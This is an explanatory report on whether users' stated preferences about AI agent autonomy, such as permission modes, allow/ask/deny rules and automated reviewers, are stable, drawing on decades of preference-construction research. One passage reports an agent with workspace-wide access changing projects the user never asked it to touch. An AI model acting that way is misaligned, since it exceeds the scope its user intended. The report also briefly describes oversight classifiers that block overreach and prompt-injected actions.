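# Are Stated Preferences About AI Agent Autonomy Stable Enough to Align To?

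## Settings for AI agents and the preferences behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending email, paying a bill or running commands on a computer. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it, read the reply and book the meeting the reply proposes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers always-on agents called "dots", and programmers give whole tasks to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro.

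Because an agent acts on its user's behalf, the companies that make agents ask users how much freedom their agents should have. A declared setting is what a user has told an agent, through a control or an instruction, about how it should behave. Decades of research on judgment give some reason to doubt that these settings accurately record what users want. People often form their answers to preference questions while answering them, and the answers change with the wording, the options shown and the default. If the same is true of settings, it is unclear how much weight an agent should give them, especially when the user's later behavior suggests a different preference.

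### Initiative, transparency and confirmation

Users have to decide how much initiative, transparency and confirmation they want from an agent. Initiative is how far the agent may start or extend work that the user did not explicitly request. Transparency is how much the agent reports of what it is doing and why. Confirmation is the requirement that the agent get approval before taking an action. A person can want a lot of one and very little of another, although people often group all three under "autonomy" in everyday talk.

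Someone who organizes volunteer events might want an agent to spot clashing shifts, draft the apologies and find a cheaper hall without being asked, but to send nothing and spend nothing until the organizer approves. This combines high initiative with strict confirmation, and companies already sell agents that work this way. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, unprompted, that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

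A bookkeeper who sends thirty invoices from a fixed list every month, by contrast, wants little initiative and little confirmation. The agent should send the invoices without asking about each one, and it should not chase late payers unprompted. The organizer's agent takes more initiative and the bookkeeper's acts with fewer checks, so it makes no sense to ask which is more autonomous. Transparency can vary independently of both. The bookkeeper may need a full log for the auditor, while the organizer may be happy with one line a day.

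Claude Code has separate controls for how readily the agent proceeds without asking, when it prompts for permission, and how much it tells the user. An output style is a set of instructions about how the agent works and writes during a session. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes one called Proactive, under which Claude starts at once and makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions instead of stopping to ask. Switching to it does not change the permission prompts. Two other styles, Concise and Explanatory, change how much Claude tells the user but not the work itself.

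The dimensions are less separate in use. An agent that looks for more things to do will propose more actions, so under strict confirmation it will also interrupt the organizer more often. Products also bundle the dimensions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode removes most permission prompts and also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who picks it to avoid the prompts therefore also gets some extra initiative.

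People also tend to divide delegation into parts when they answer questions about it in their own words. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI, showing each of them nine scenarios from a pool of 45 that ranged from travel booking to emotional support. In their open-ended answers, participants often favored letting the AI carry out much of a task while a human stayed involved or kept the final say. The study describes delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. These four parts do not correspond neatly to initiative, transparency and confirmation, and the scenarios were hypothetical, but the answers fit poorly on a single scale from less to more delegation.

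In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. In the version that later became standard, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then must inform the human, and at level 8 it informs the human only on request. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied the levels separately to acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An email agent could therefore rank high for sorting an inbox and low for sending messages. But the levels still put asking and reporting on a single scale,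 where reporting becomes a question only once approval is no longer required. They also assume the task is already given, so they don't cover initiative.

### The forms a setting takes

The broadest setting is the mode, which sets a baseline for a whole session. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working directory freely, and a third lets it research and propose changes but not make them. The user can cycle through the modes with a keystroke.

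Anyone inferring a preference from a user's current mode first has to find out how it was set, because the user may not have chosen it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode at launch as an optional preview, and by default the agent asked before every file write and shell command. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. People who had saved a different mode keep it, though on several plans the software asks them once whether they want to switch. Those who had saved nothing see a notice, but the same people would start in Manual if their organization had applied the configuration for American health-privacy law.

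A rule is narrower and attaches to a tool or a class of actions. Rules usually come in three kinds: allow, ask and deny. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a user who has both an allow rule and an ask rule for a tool will still see a prompt. ChatGPT has a coarser version for connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options. "Always ask" prompts the user even before the agent reads anything; "Allow read actions" lets the agent read freely but makes it ask before making changes; "Allow low-risk actions" also approves milder changes; and "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions. OpenAI gives sending an email as one example of an action that may need extra review. These are standing rules, which the user makes in advance to cover a whole class of later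 actions. A runtime approval is the yes or no that a user gives to a single action when the agent proposes it.

Some approval prompts let users set a policy for later actions while deciding on the current one. A ChatGPT approval card may offer "Always allow" as well as "Allow once", and some Claude Code prompts include an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

A user can also write an instruction, such as "check with me before you email a client", in the conversation or in a file that the agent loads each time. This is the most flexible form, since a sentence can draw distinctions that no menu has, but it is also the weakest. Anthropic explains that the software around the model enforces permission rules, whereas written instructions shape what Claude tries to do without changing what Claude Code allows. The same is true of output styles, including the Proactive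 style's instruction to check with the user before deleting data.

In the newest form, the user hands the decision to an automated reviewer. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) announced Kiro's version in November. Kiro first applies any allow, ask or deny rule the user has made. If no rule covers the action, a language model reviews it. Kiro then runs the action if the model judges it safe, blocks it if the model judges it unsafe, and asks the user if the model cannot decide. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user. In Codex, a reviewer agent takes the user's place in approvals, but the main agent keeps the same limits on files and network access (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). OpenAI's dots combine two of the forms, with Custom Rules where owners set their preferences and a separate check before a dot acts (*How we build safety,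 security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

These reviewers mostly check for danger and overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's request authorized. Anthropic uses a second model, a classifier, to block actions that escalate beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. A routine but tactless email to a client could pass all of these tests, and the user might still have wanted to read it first. Both Anthropic and Amazon let users set an explicit ask rule, which still produces a prompt when the reviewer is on.

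### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a setting or an instruction. A revealed preference is what an analyst infers they want from their choices. Economists have built on the idea of revealed preference since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. If a shopper buys tea when coffee was available at the same price, the analyst infers that the shopper prefers tea. The inference is justified only if the shopper noticed the coffee and was choosing between drinks, rather than grabbing whatever was nearest the till.

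This report treats a declared setting as a stated preference because it describes how the user wants the agent to behave. It also resembles a revealed preference, since the user chooses it from a menu and, unlike a survey answer, it changes what happens next. Runtime approvals are choices, so they are candidates for revealed preferences.

Aligning an agent to a preference means making that preference the agent's target. In a case the user never mentioned, such as a reply to a new client at eleven at night, an agent aligned to stated preferences infers what to do from the user's setting, while one aligned to revealed preferences infers it from the user's past approvals. Either agent can follow its target perfectly and still serve the user badly if the target is wrong.

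### The user who approved forty emails

A user might connect an agent to a work mailbox and select "ask before sending email" in the settings, then some days later approve all forty messages the agent proposes in one day without opening any of them. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting is nearly equivalent to the one in this example. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that the ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app also requires explicit approval for each outgoing message unless the user turns that off.

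Perhaps the user's preference has changed, and after a few days of good drafts they trust the agent enough that they would pick a looser setting if asked today. Experience does have this effect on some people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. An unchanged setting is only weak evidence that the user's preference is also unchanged, since the user may have forgotten where the setting is, and ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" for every kind of action.

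It is also possible that the setting never reflected a preference. The user may not have thought about the question before setup and may have taken the option that sounded prudent. With a different list of options, or another one already ticked, the same user might have chosen another setting and felt just as sure of it. On this reading, the user had no settled view that could change between setup and the fortieth email.

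Alternatively, the approvals may not express a preference at all. The user may still want to see what goes out, but has a deadline and by the tenth prompt is approving out of habit. Several of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described this. One had worried about permissions at first, found that the requests all looked alike, and "stopped caring"; another approved requests without much thought when rushing. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that a user wants the system to decide the same way in future. These are self-reports from people who write software, and email may differ. But long runs of approvals are not unusual, given that Kiro's users approved 97.1% of requests in one sampled week.

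The log of forty approvals looks the same in all three cases, but the sensible response differs. If the user's preference changed, the agent should stop asking. If the user's attention ran out, fewer, clearer prompts would be better than none, because the user still wants the protection. If there was never a preference behind the setting, the log and the setting are both poor guides, and someone will have to ask the user again in a better way. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For instance, the user may have come to trust the agent with messages to colleagues but was just tired when the messages to clients came up.

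Users can also permit actions they don't intend. One interviewee in the same study gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed. If the thirty-first email went to the wrong client, the record would likewise show that the user had authorized it.

A setting such as "ask before sending email" raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it accurately reports something the user wanted at setup and still wants. The second is whether it binds the agent, so that the agent must ask before sending the forty-first message because the user told it to and has not taken that back. Evidence about the user's mind bears directly on the first question but does not settle the second, since a person can give an order hastily, for no reason they could later name, and still expect others to follow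 it until they withdraw it.

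## What it means to say that preferences are constructed

A user who has never thought about whether an AI agent should need approval to send email will still pick an option when a setup screen offers the choice. Psychologists call a preference constructed when people form it while answering or choosing, rather than simply retrieving it from memory. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People constructing a preference still draw on real considerations, but the question partly determines which ones come to mind and how much each counts.

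Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best. The first umpire represents the main rival view, that people have definite values but report them imperfectly.

### Procedure invariance and the two bets

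Economists have traditionally assumed that a person has a ranking of the options and that any fair way of asking will bring it out. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. Weighing meets it: a pan balance shows which of two stones is heavier, a sliding scale gives each stone its own number, and the two instruments agree on the order. For preferences, the counterpart of the balance is a choice between two options, and the counterpart of the scale is a price for each. (A separate requirement says that the description of the options should not matter either, and framing effects violate that one.)

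The classic test is by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, meaning the average payoff over many plays. In each pair a "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large one. One pair was:

- P bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1 (expected value $3.95)
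- $ bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2 (expected value $3.94)

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who would rather play the P bet should want more money for it than for the $ bet. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The choices were not mostly toss-ups, since 65% of the students never rated their preference as "slight".

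Those bets were imaginary, but in a third experiment 14 students played for money. They faced each choice and each price three times, and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with one student who saw the pair above converted into points. The student chose the P bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. Answers like these can cost money, because the student could buy the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the preferred P bet, sell that for 400, and end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. The cycle could then repeat. When the experimenters pressed the 11 students who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused to change any answers and insisted that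 both reflected how they felt.

The pattern also held outside the laboratory. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a game run by a professional dealer at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 volunteers played complete games with their own money, at 5 to 25 cents a chip. Among the favorable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times and then priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They made the opposite reversal in 25 of 255 cases (10%). The game also included unfavorable bets, which players would pay to avoid. Players priced these mainly by the possible loss, which was large for the $ bet, and in 76% of the cases where they chose the $ bet, they then priced it as the worse of the two. This result is evidence against the idea that players asked high prices just to keep gambling, although Lichtenstein and Slovic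 had to exclude about a third of the unfavorable pairs because one bet got a positive price and the other a negative one.

### What the economists could not remove

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted these findings. Their *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They started from thirteen ways the result might be an artifact. Perhaps the stakes were too low, or winnings from early rounds changed later answers. Perhaps people who felt indifferent had no way to say so, or people asked high selling prices out of a bargaining habit. Participants might also have behaved oddly because psychologists were in charge, so economists ran the new sessions.

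Paying participants for their answers did not reduce the reversals. Grether and Plott found more of them with money at stake, though later theorists have questioned the measure behind that comparison. The reversals persisted when other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on a desk in front of participants. Slovic recounts that two later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who set up an agent get slower feedback and face no penalties for inconsistent settings.

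### Could it all be measurement error?

Slovic concludes from these results that people construct many of their rankings while answering. His argument is that equivalent procedures give people different rankings of the same options, but would elicit the same ranking, apart from random error, if people already had one in mind. The experiments establish the difference well, so most of the dispute is about whether something other than construction could explain it.

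Random error is the simplest candidate. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and someone who really prefers the P bet might price it carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a small model. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and suppose people misreport their preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the P bet wins both the choice and the higher price, *d* the share in which the $ bet wins both, *b* the share in which people choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher, and *c* the share with the opposite reversal. The model then implies

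*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The model comes closest to these values at *p* = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all cases.

This rules out errors that are equally likely for every bet, but errors could still favor one bet over the other. A careless seller might ask almost any price up to $16 for the $ bet, but no sensible seller would ask more than $4 for the P bet, so careless pricing alone would favor the $ bet. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, classified a considerable fraction of reversals as pricing errors and found that errors in choosing played only a minor role.

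Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) ran the most informative test of this reply in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, measuring the variability in people's choices instead of assuming it. In one experiment, 101 people chose between a bet and various sums of cash, facing each pairing four times. The $ bet was a 30% chance of £40, the P bet was a 70% chance of £15, and the cash ranged from £4 to £12. A bet's value to a person was the sum at which they took the bet about half the time, so nobody had to state a price. When these values were compared with the same people's direct choices between the two bets, only 10 of the 101 showed a strict reversal in either direction. But when asked to state values directly, the same people showed the usual strong pattern of reversals. Their choices varied from one occasion to the next but mostly fitted a consistent order,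 while stating a price led them to a different order.

Reversals could also occur without violating procedure invariance if people's preferences were not consistent. Someone might truly prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet. Their prices would then accurately reflect a circular preference. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested for this in 1990 by adding a sum of cash between a person's prices for the two bets and seeing what the person chose. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices, and the rest violated procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the reversal occurred because people overpriced the $ bet, naming a price higher than the cash they would take in its place. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that using a few preset sums could miss some people's circular preferences, but their own finer-grained experiment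 led to broadly the same conclusion.

So random error does not explain away the reversals, but the second premise is still too strong. A ranking could exist in the mind and be distorted by one procedure, as a faulty scale distorts weight. On this view, choice reveals the real ranking and pricing distorts it. Even the Las Vegas report took something like this position. In it, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that people's shortcuts may do an injustice to their "underlying system of values".

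Choice has distortions of its own. In a study by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), one road-safety program would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while another would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of participants picked the program with fewer casualties. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the program with fewer casualties. It's hard to say which group reported its real values. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found a similar problem within individuals. A person's estimated taste for risk under one procedure did not predict their estimate under another, but people who answered noisily under one tended to do so under the other.

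The argument is strongest when options are close in value and differ on more than one dimension, because no way of asking about them is clearly neutral. It is much weaker when one option is far better than the other. When Loomes and Pogrebna cut the chance of winning £40 to 15%, people chose the P bet 98.5% of the time. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has also argued that some preferences exist before anyone asks about them. A user's wish that an agent never empty their bank account probably doesn't depend on how the question is asked, but the choice between "ask before sending email" and "ask before emailing people outside the company" may well be close enough that it does.

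### How the question shapes the answer

According to the oldest account of the mechanism, the response format changes how much weight each feature gets. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually by too little. A choice has no obvious starting point, and the probabilities count for more. Lichtenstein and Slovic found signs of this in an experiment with 49 pairs of bets. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher, but the size of the prizes had no effect on what they chose. Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

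If matching units cause reversals, there should be fewer when the prizes are not money. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two (reviewed by Slovic). Collins and James changed the response rather than the prize, asking people for the probability of winning that would make a bet as good as a given sum of cash. This also produced fewer reversals, and a model of random choice could account for those that remained. But matching units cannot fully explain reversals, because many remained in both studies. Schmidt and Hey also rejected matching units as the sole explanation.

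If this account holds for agents, users who are asked "up to what amount may the agent pay without asking?" will think mostly about the amount. If the same users had to choose between two written policies, they might think more about how likely a mistake is, or whether they could get the money back. This is an extrapolation from gambling and would need to be tested on real settings.

Query theory instead explains the shift by the order in which reasons come to mind. *Aspects of Endowment* (Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan, 2007) applied it to the finding that people who have been given a mug typically demand at least twice as much to part with it as other people would accept in cash instead of the mug. On their theory, people search their memory for answers to a series of questions, one at a time, and the early answers make later ones harder to recall. Owners begin with reasons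 to keep the mug, and the others begin with reasons to take the cash. Participants listed their thoughts as they decided, and the content and order of those thoughts predicted the prices. When Johnson and colleagues had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap could disappear. A setup screen with the question "What should the agent check with you first?" might likewise bring embarrassing mistakes to mind before the hours saved.

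A third account, coherent arbitrariness, concerns the overall level of people's answers. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec introduced it in a 2003 paper of that name. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount matching the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. Those with digits above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than those below it. Students in the top fifth by digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth.

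The students' answers were nevertheless orderly, and more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. An arbitrary number had set the level of their prices, but they priced the items sensibly relative to one another. Later experiments have found much smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) reported only weak anchoring with ordinary goods and lotteries, and Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) could not reproduce the full effect from a companion experiment with unpleasant noises. The size of the keyboard gap is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. But however large the effect is, a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still have an arbitrary starting point. If a user lets an agent spend $50 on groceries and $200 on travel without asking, the ordering probably reflects something the user cares about,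 but the amounts may depend more on the first figure on the screen.

### Two senses of "constructed"

Researchers use "constructed" in two senses, which Caleb Warren, Peter McGraw and Leaf Van Boven distinguish in *Values and preferences* (2011). In the first sense, a preference is constructed if it changes with the context. They argue that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judgment. For example, people's goals shape their preferences, and goals vary with the situation. In the second sense, a preference is constructed to the extent that a person calculates it while judging or choosing, which depends on their goals, their mental capacity at the time and their experience.

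A preference can be stable even if people work it out only when asked. Few people know the product of 17 and 24 from memory, but anyone who calculates it correctly gets 408 each time. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has never considered how often an agent should report might think about the auditor's deadlines, settle on a weekly log, and reach the same answer by the same reasoning next month. Preferences can also vary with context for good reason. A user may want strict confirmation for a work mailbox and none for a hobby newsletter because the consequences differ.

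The experiments are troubling because people's answers changed with things that gave them no reason to want something different, such as whether they were asked to make a choice or name a price. An agent can learn something useful from a preference that varies with the recipient of an email, but a preference that varies with the layout of the settings page mostly reflects the layout.

### Having no attitude at all

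People sometimes answer a question only because an answer is expected, without having even a constructed preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when Americans were asked the same policy questions at intervals, many gave answers that were barely related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They differ from constructed preferences, which people form by weighing real considerations, even though the weights shift with the question.

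Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied the distinction to AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers use its predictions to train the first. Ghafouri and colleagues searched one public dataset and found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same exchange more than once with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a plain "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

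The researchers classed the greeting as a non-attitude, since it offers little to have a preference about, and the role-model answer as a constructed preference, since a reader could reasonably see it as either balanced or evasive. Of the 44 cases, they classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They had already selected these cases for their inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also sorted the cases largely by content. A person who rated a greeting 10 and later 100 might instead have been careless, or might have changed their idea of what the scale was for.

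Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, to test the effect of wording. Across pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. Less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, so averaging over everyone does not cancel their inconsistency. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests.

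Most of these ratings held up reasonably well under rewording, so the results do not show that feedback is mostly noise. They do suggest that a settings page could collect two kinds of weak answer that look the same. One comes from a user who is torn between speed and safety and might answer more usefully if the question were better. The other comes from a user who has no view on whether an agent should log its file searches and will click something however the question is worded.

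### Defending a choice one did not make

If people construct preferences as they go, asking for their reasons is a risky way to learn which preferences are solid. Research on choice blindness shows that people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had turned down.

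Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to feedback for AI training. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading identifying it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had picked a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, but praised the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate" when it was shown as their choice.

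That example is more dramatic than the typical case. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the content of the swapped response. Another 34.5% fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so something of the first judgment seems to have survived the swap in those cases. A further 35.5% were too vague to assign to either response, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, so some of the silence was probably politeness or uncertainty. The page also showed just one response, with no label to compare against. Wu did not ask people to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stuck with their original choices.

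The experiment shows that a fluent reason for a choice is weak evidence that the person made that choice. The 91% figure isn't an error rate for human feedback, because ordinary rating tasks don't swap people's answers. To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu also randomly reversed 10% of the training labels for a small reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings. This lowered the model's usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers who watched that score alone could easily miss the problem.

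The same thing could happen with agent settings. A programmer whose Claude Code started in auto mode by default might tell a colleague that constant prompts break their concentration. That could be true, and it could describe what they want from now on, but it is poor evidence that they chose the mode.

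## How framing, menus and defaults move choices

Someone who sets up an AI agent chooses from a list of options that a company has written and ordered, often with one already selected. Psychologists have found that such choices can depend on the wording, the other options and which answer is preselected. In replications, framing effects hold up well, default effects are smaller than first reported, and the most famous menu effect often fails to appear.

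### The same option in different words

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these 152 students, 72% chose the first program. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these 155 students chose the first program, even though saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Since the groups differed only in the wording they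 saw, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other description.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts a little less than the one before. Suppose that saving *n* lives feels worth √*n*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people prefer the certain program. If losing *n* lives feels like −√*n*, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. The square root is only an illustration, and any curve that flattens as gains and losses grow gives the same switch, as long as people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities.

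The effect is real but smaller than it first looked. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,200 people. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), against 1.13 in the original; by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and about equally strong online and in laboratories, and inside and outside the United States. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four replications of findings from the 1981 paper, all successful. In one of them, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), 49% of participants would go to another branch of a store for a discount on a cheap item, but only 32% for the same discount on an expensive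 one.

Framing effects shrink under some conditions. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that the framing effect in the disease problem survives most changes of design. Describing a single feature in different ways, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat, also has a reliable effect, but it fades or vanishes once people try the product. Whether a message stresses the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting makes very little difference. In experiments from 1995, Kühberger found that the disease effect disappeared when the certain option mentioned both the people saved and the people not saved.

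Suppose a settings screen offers "ask me before acting" and "work without interruptions". Each label states a benefit of its setting and omits the drawback. A company could try to steer users toward the first by renaming the second "act without my approval", or toward the second by renaming the first "stop and wait for me". Kühberger would call this emphasis framing, because the labels draw attention to different consequences instead of restating the same one. A user who responds to them isn't necessarily being inconsistent, since a label may remind them of something that matters. The prediction that such labels would move many users is an extrapolation from other kinds of choice.

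Claude Code already provides a purer example. According to Anthropic, a programmer can start the mode that skips permission prompts either with a flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or by setting the mode to `bypassPermissions`. Both give the agent the same powers, but only the flag's name includes a warning.

The wording experiment closest to a permission rule compares "allow" with "forbid". In 1941 Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a far larger effect (*d* = 1.96), though its size varied considerably between samples. If the pattern carried over to agents, more users would refuse to "allow the agent to email people outside the company" than would choose to "forbid" it, so some users' settings would depend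 on which verb the question used.

The wording of a consent question can change how many people agree, but the direction of the effect can differ between questions. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, asked 1,920 Americans recruited online whether they would like to hear about more surveys. When the line above the yes and no buttons read "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% agreed to be contacted. When it read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", only 28.9% agreed, which meant pressing "No". About half of the same people also answered a question about receiving information on organ donation, and the effect was reversed, with 24.9% agreeing under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative.

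Most people pressed "Yes" to both versions of the survey question and "No" to both versions of the organ-donation question. Each screen also had an introductory question asking whether the person would be interested, and many people probably answered that and overlooked the "NOT". If so, much of the 63-point gap reflects misreading rather than a change in what people wanted. Users could misread a switch labeled "Don't ask before sending" in the same way and get an agent that does the opposite of what they intended.

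Adding a reason to a permission request also changes how people respond. In *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior*, Joshua Tan and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users, who approved requests more often when the app's developer had included an explanation. This is weaker evidence of a framing effect, because an explanation can give users real information.

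People may also accept settings one at a time that they would reject as a set. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Nearly three-quarters chose both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options most of them turned down amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When another 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better pair. A user might similarly let an agent read private files and post to websites, because each permission is useful, without considering that the agent could now post the private files. Even a careful user could miss this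 if the screen shows each permission on its own line.

### What else is on the menu

A menu effect is a change in the choice between two options caused by adding, removing or rearranging others. According to most theories of choice, a new option can take customers from existing ones but cannot make any of them more popular. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported a violation of this rule, now called the decoy effect. Participants chose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described on two scales, like price and quality. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than one option on both scales but worse than the other on only one. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but adding it raised the share of the option that beat it on both scales by about nine percentage points on average.

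An agent's settings could contain a decoy by accident. Suppose one setting produces twenty prompts a day and catches nearly every mistake, while another produces two prompts and catches most. A third setting that produces thirty prompts and catches slightly fewer mistakes than the first, but more than the second, would be a decoy for the first. It might make twenty prompts seem more reasonable.

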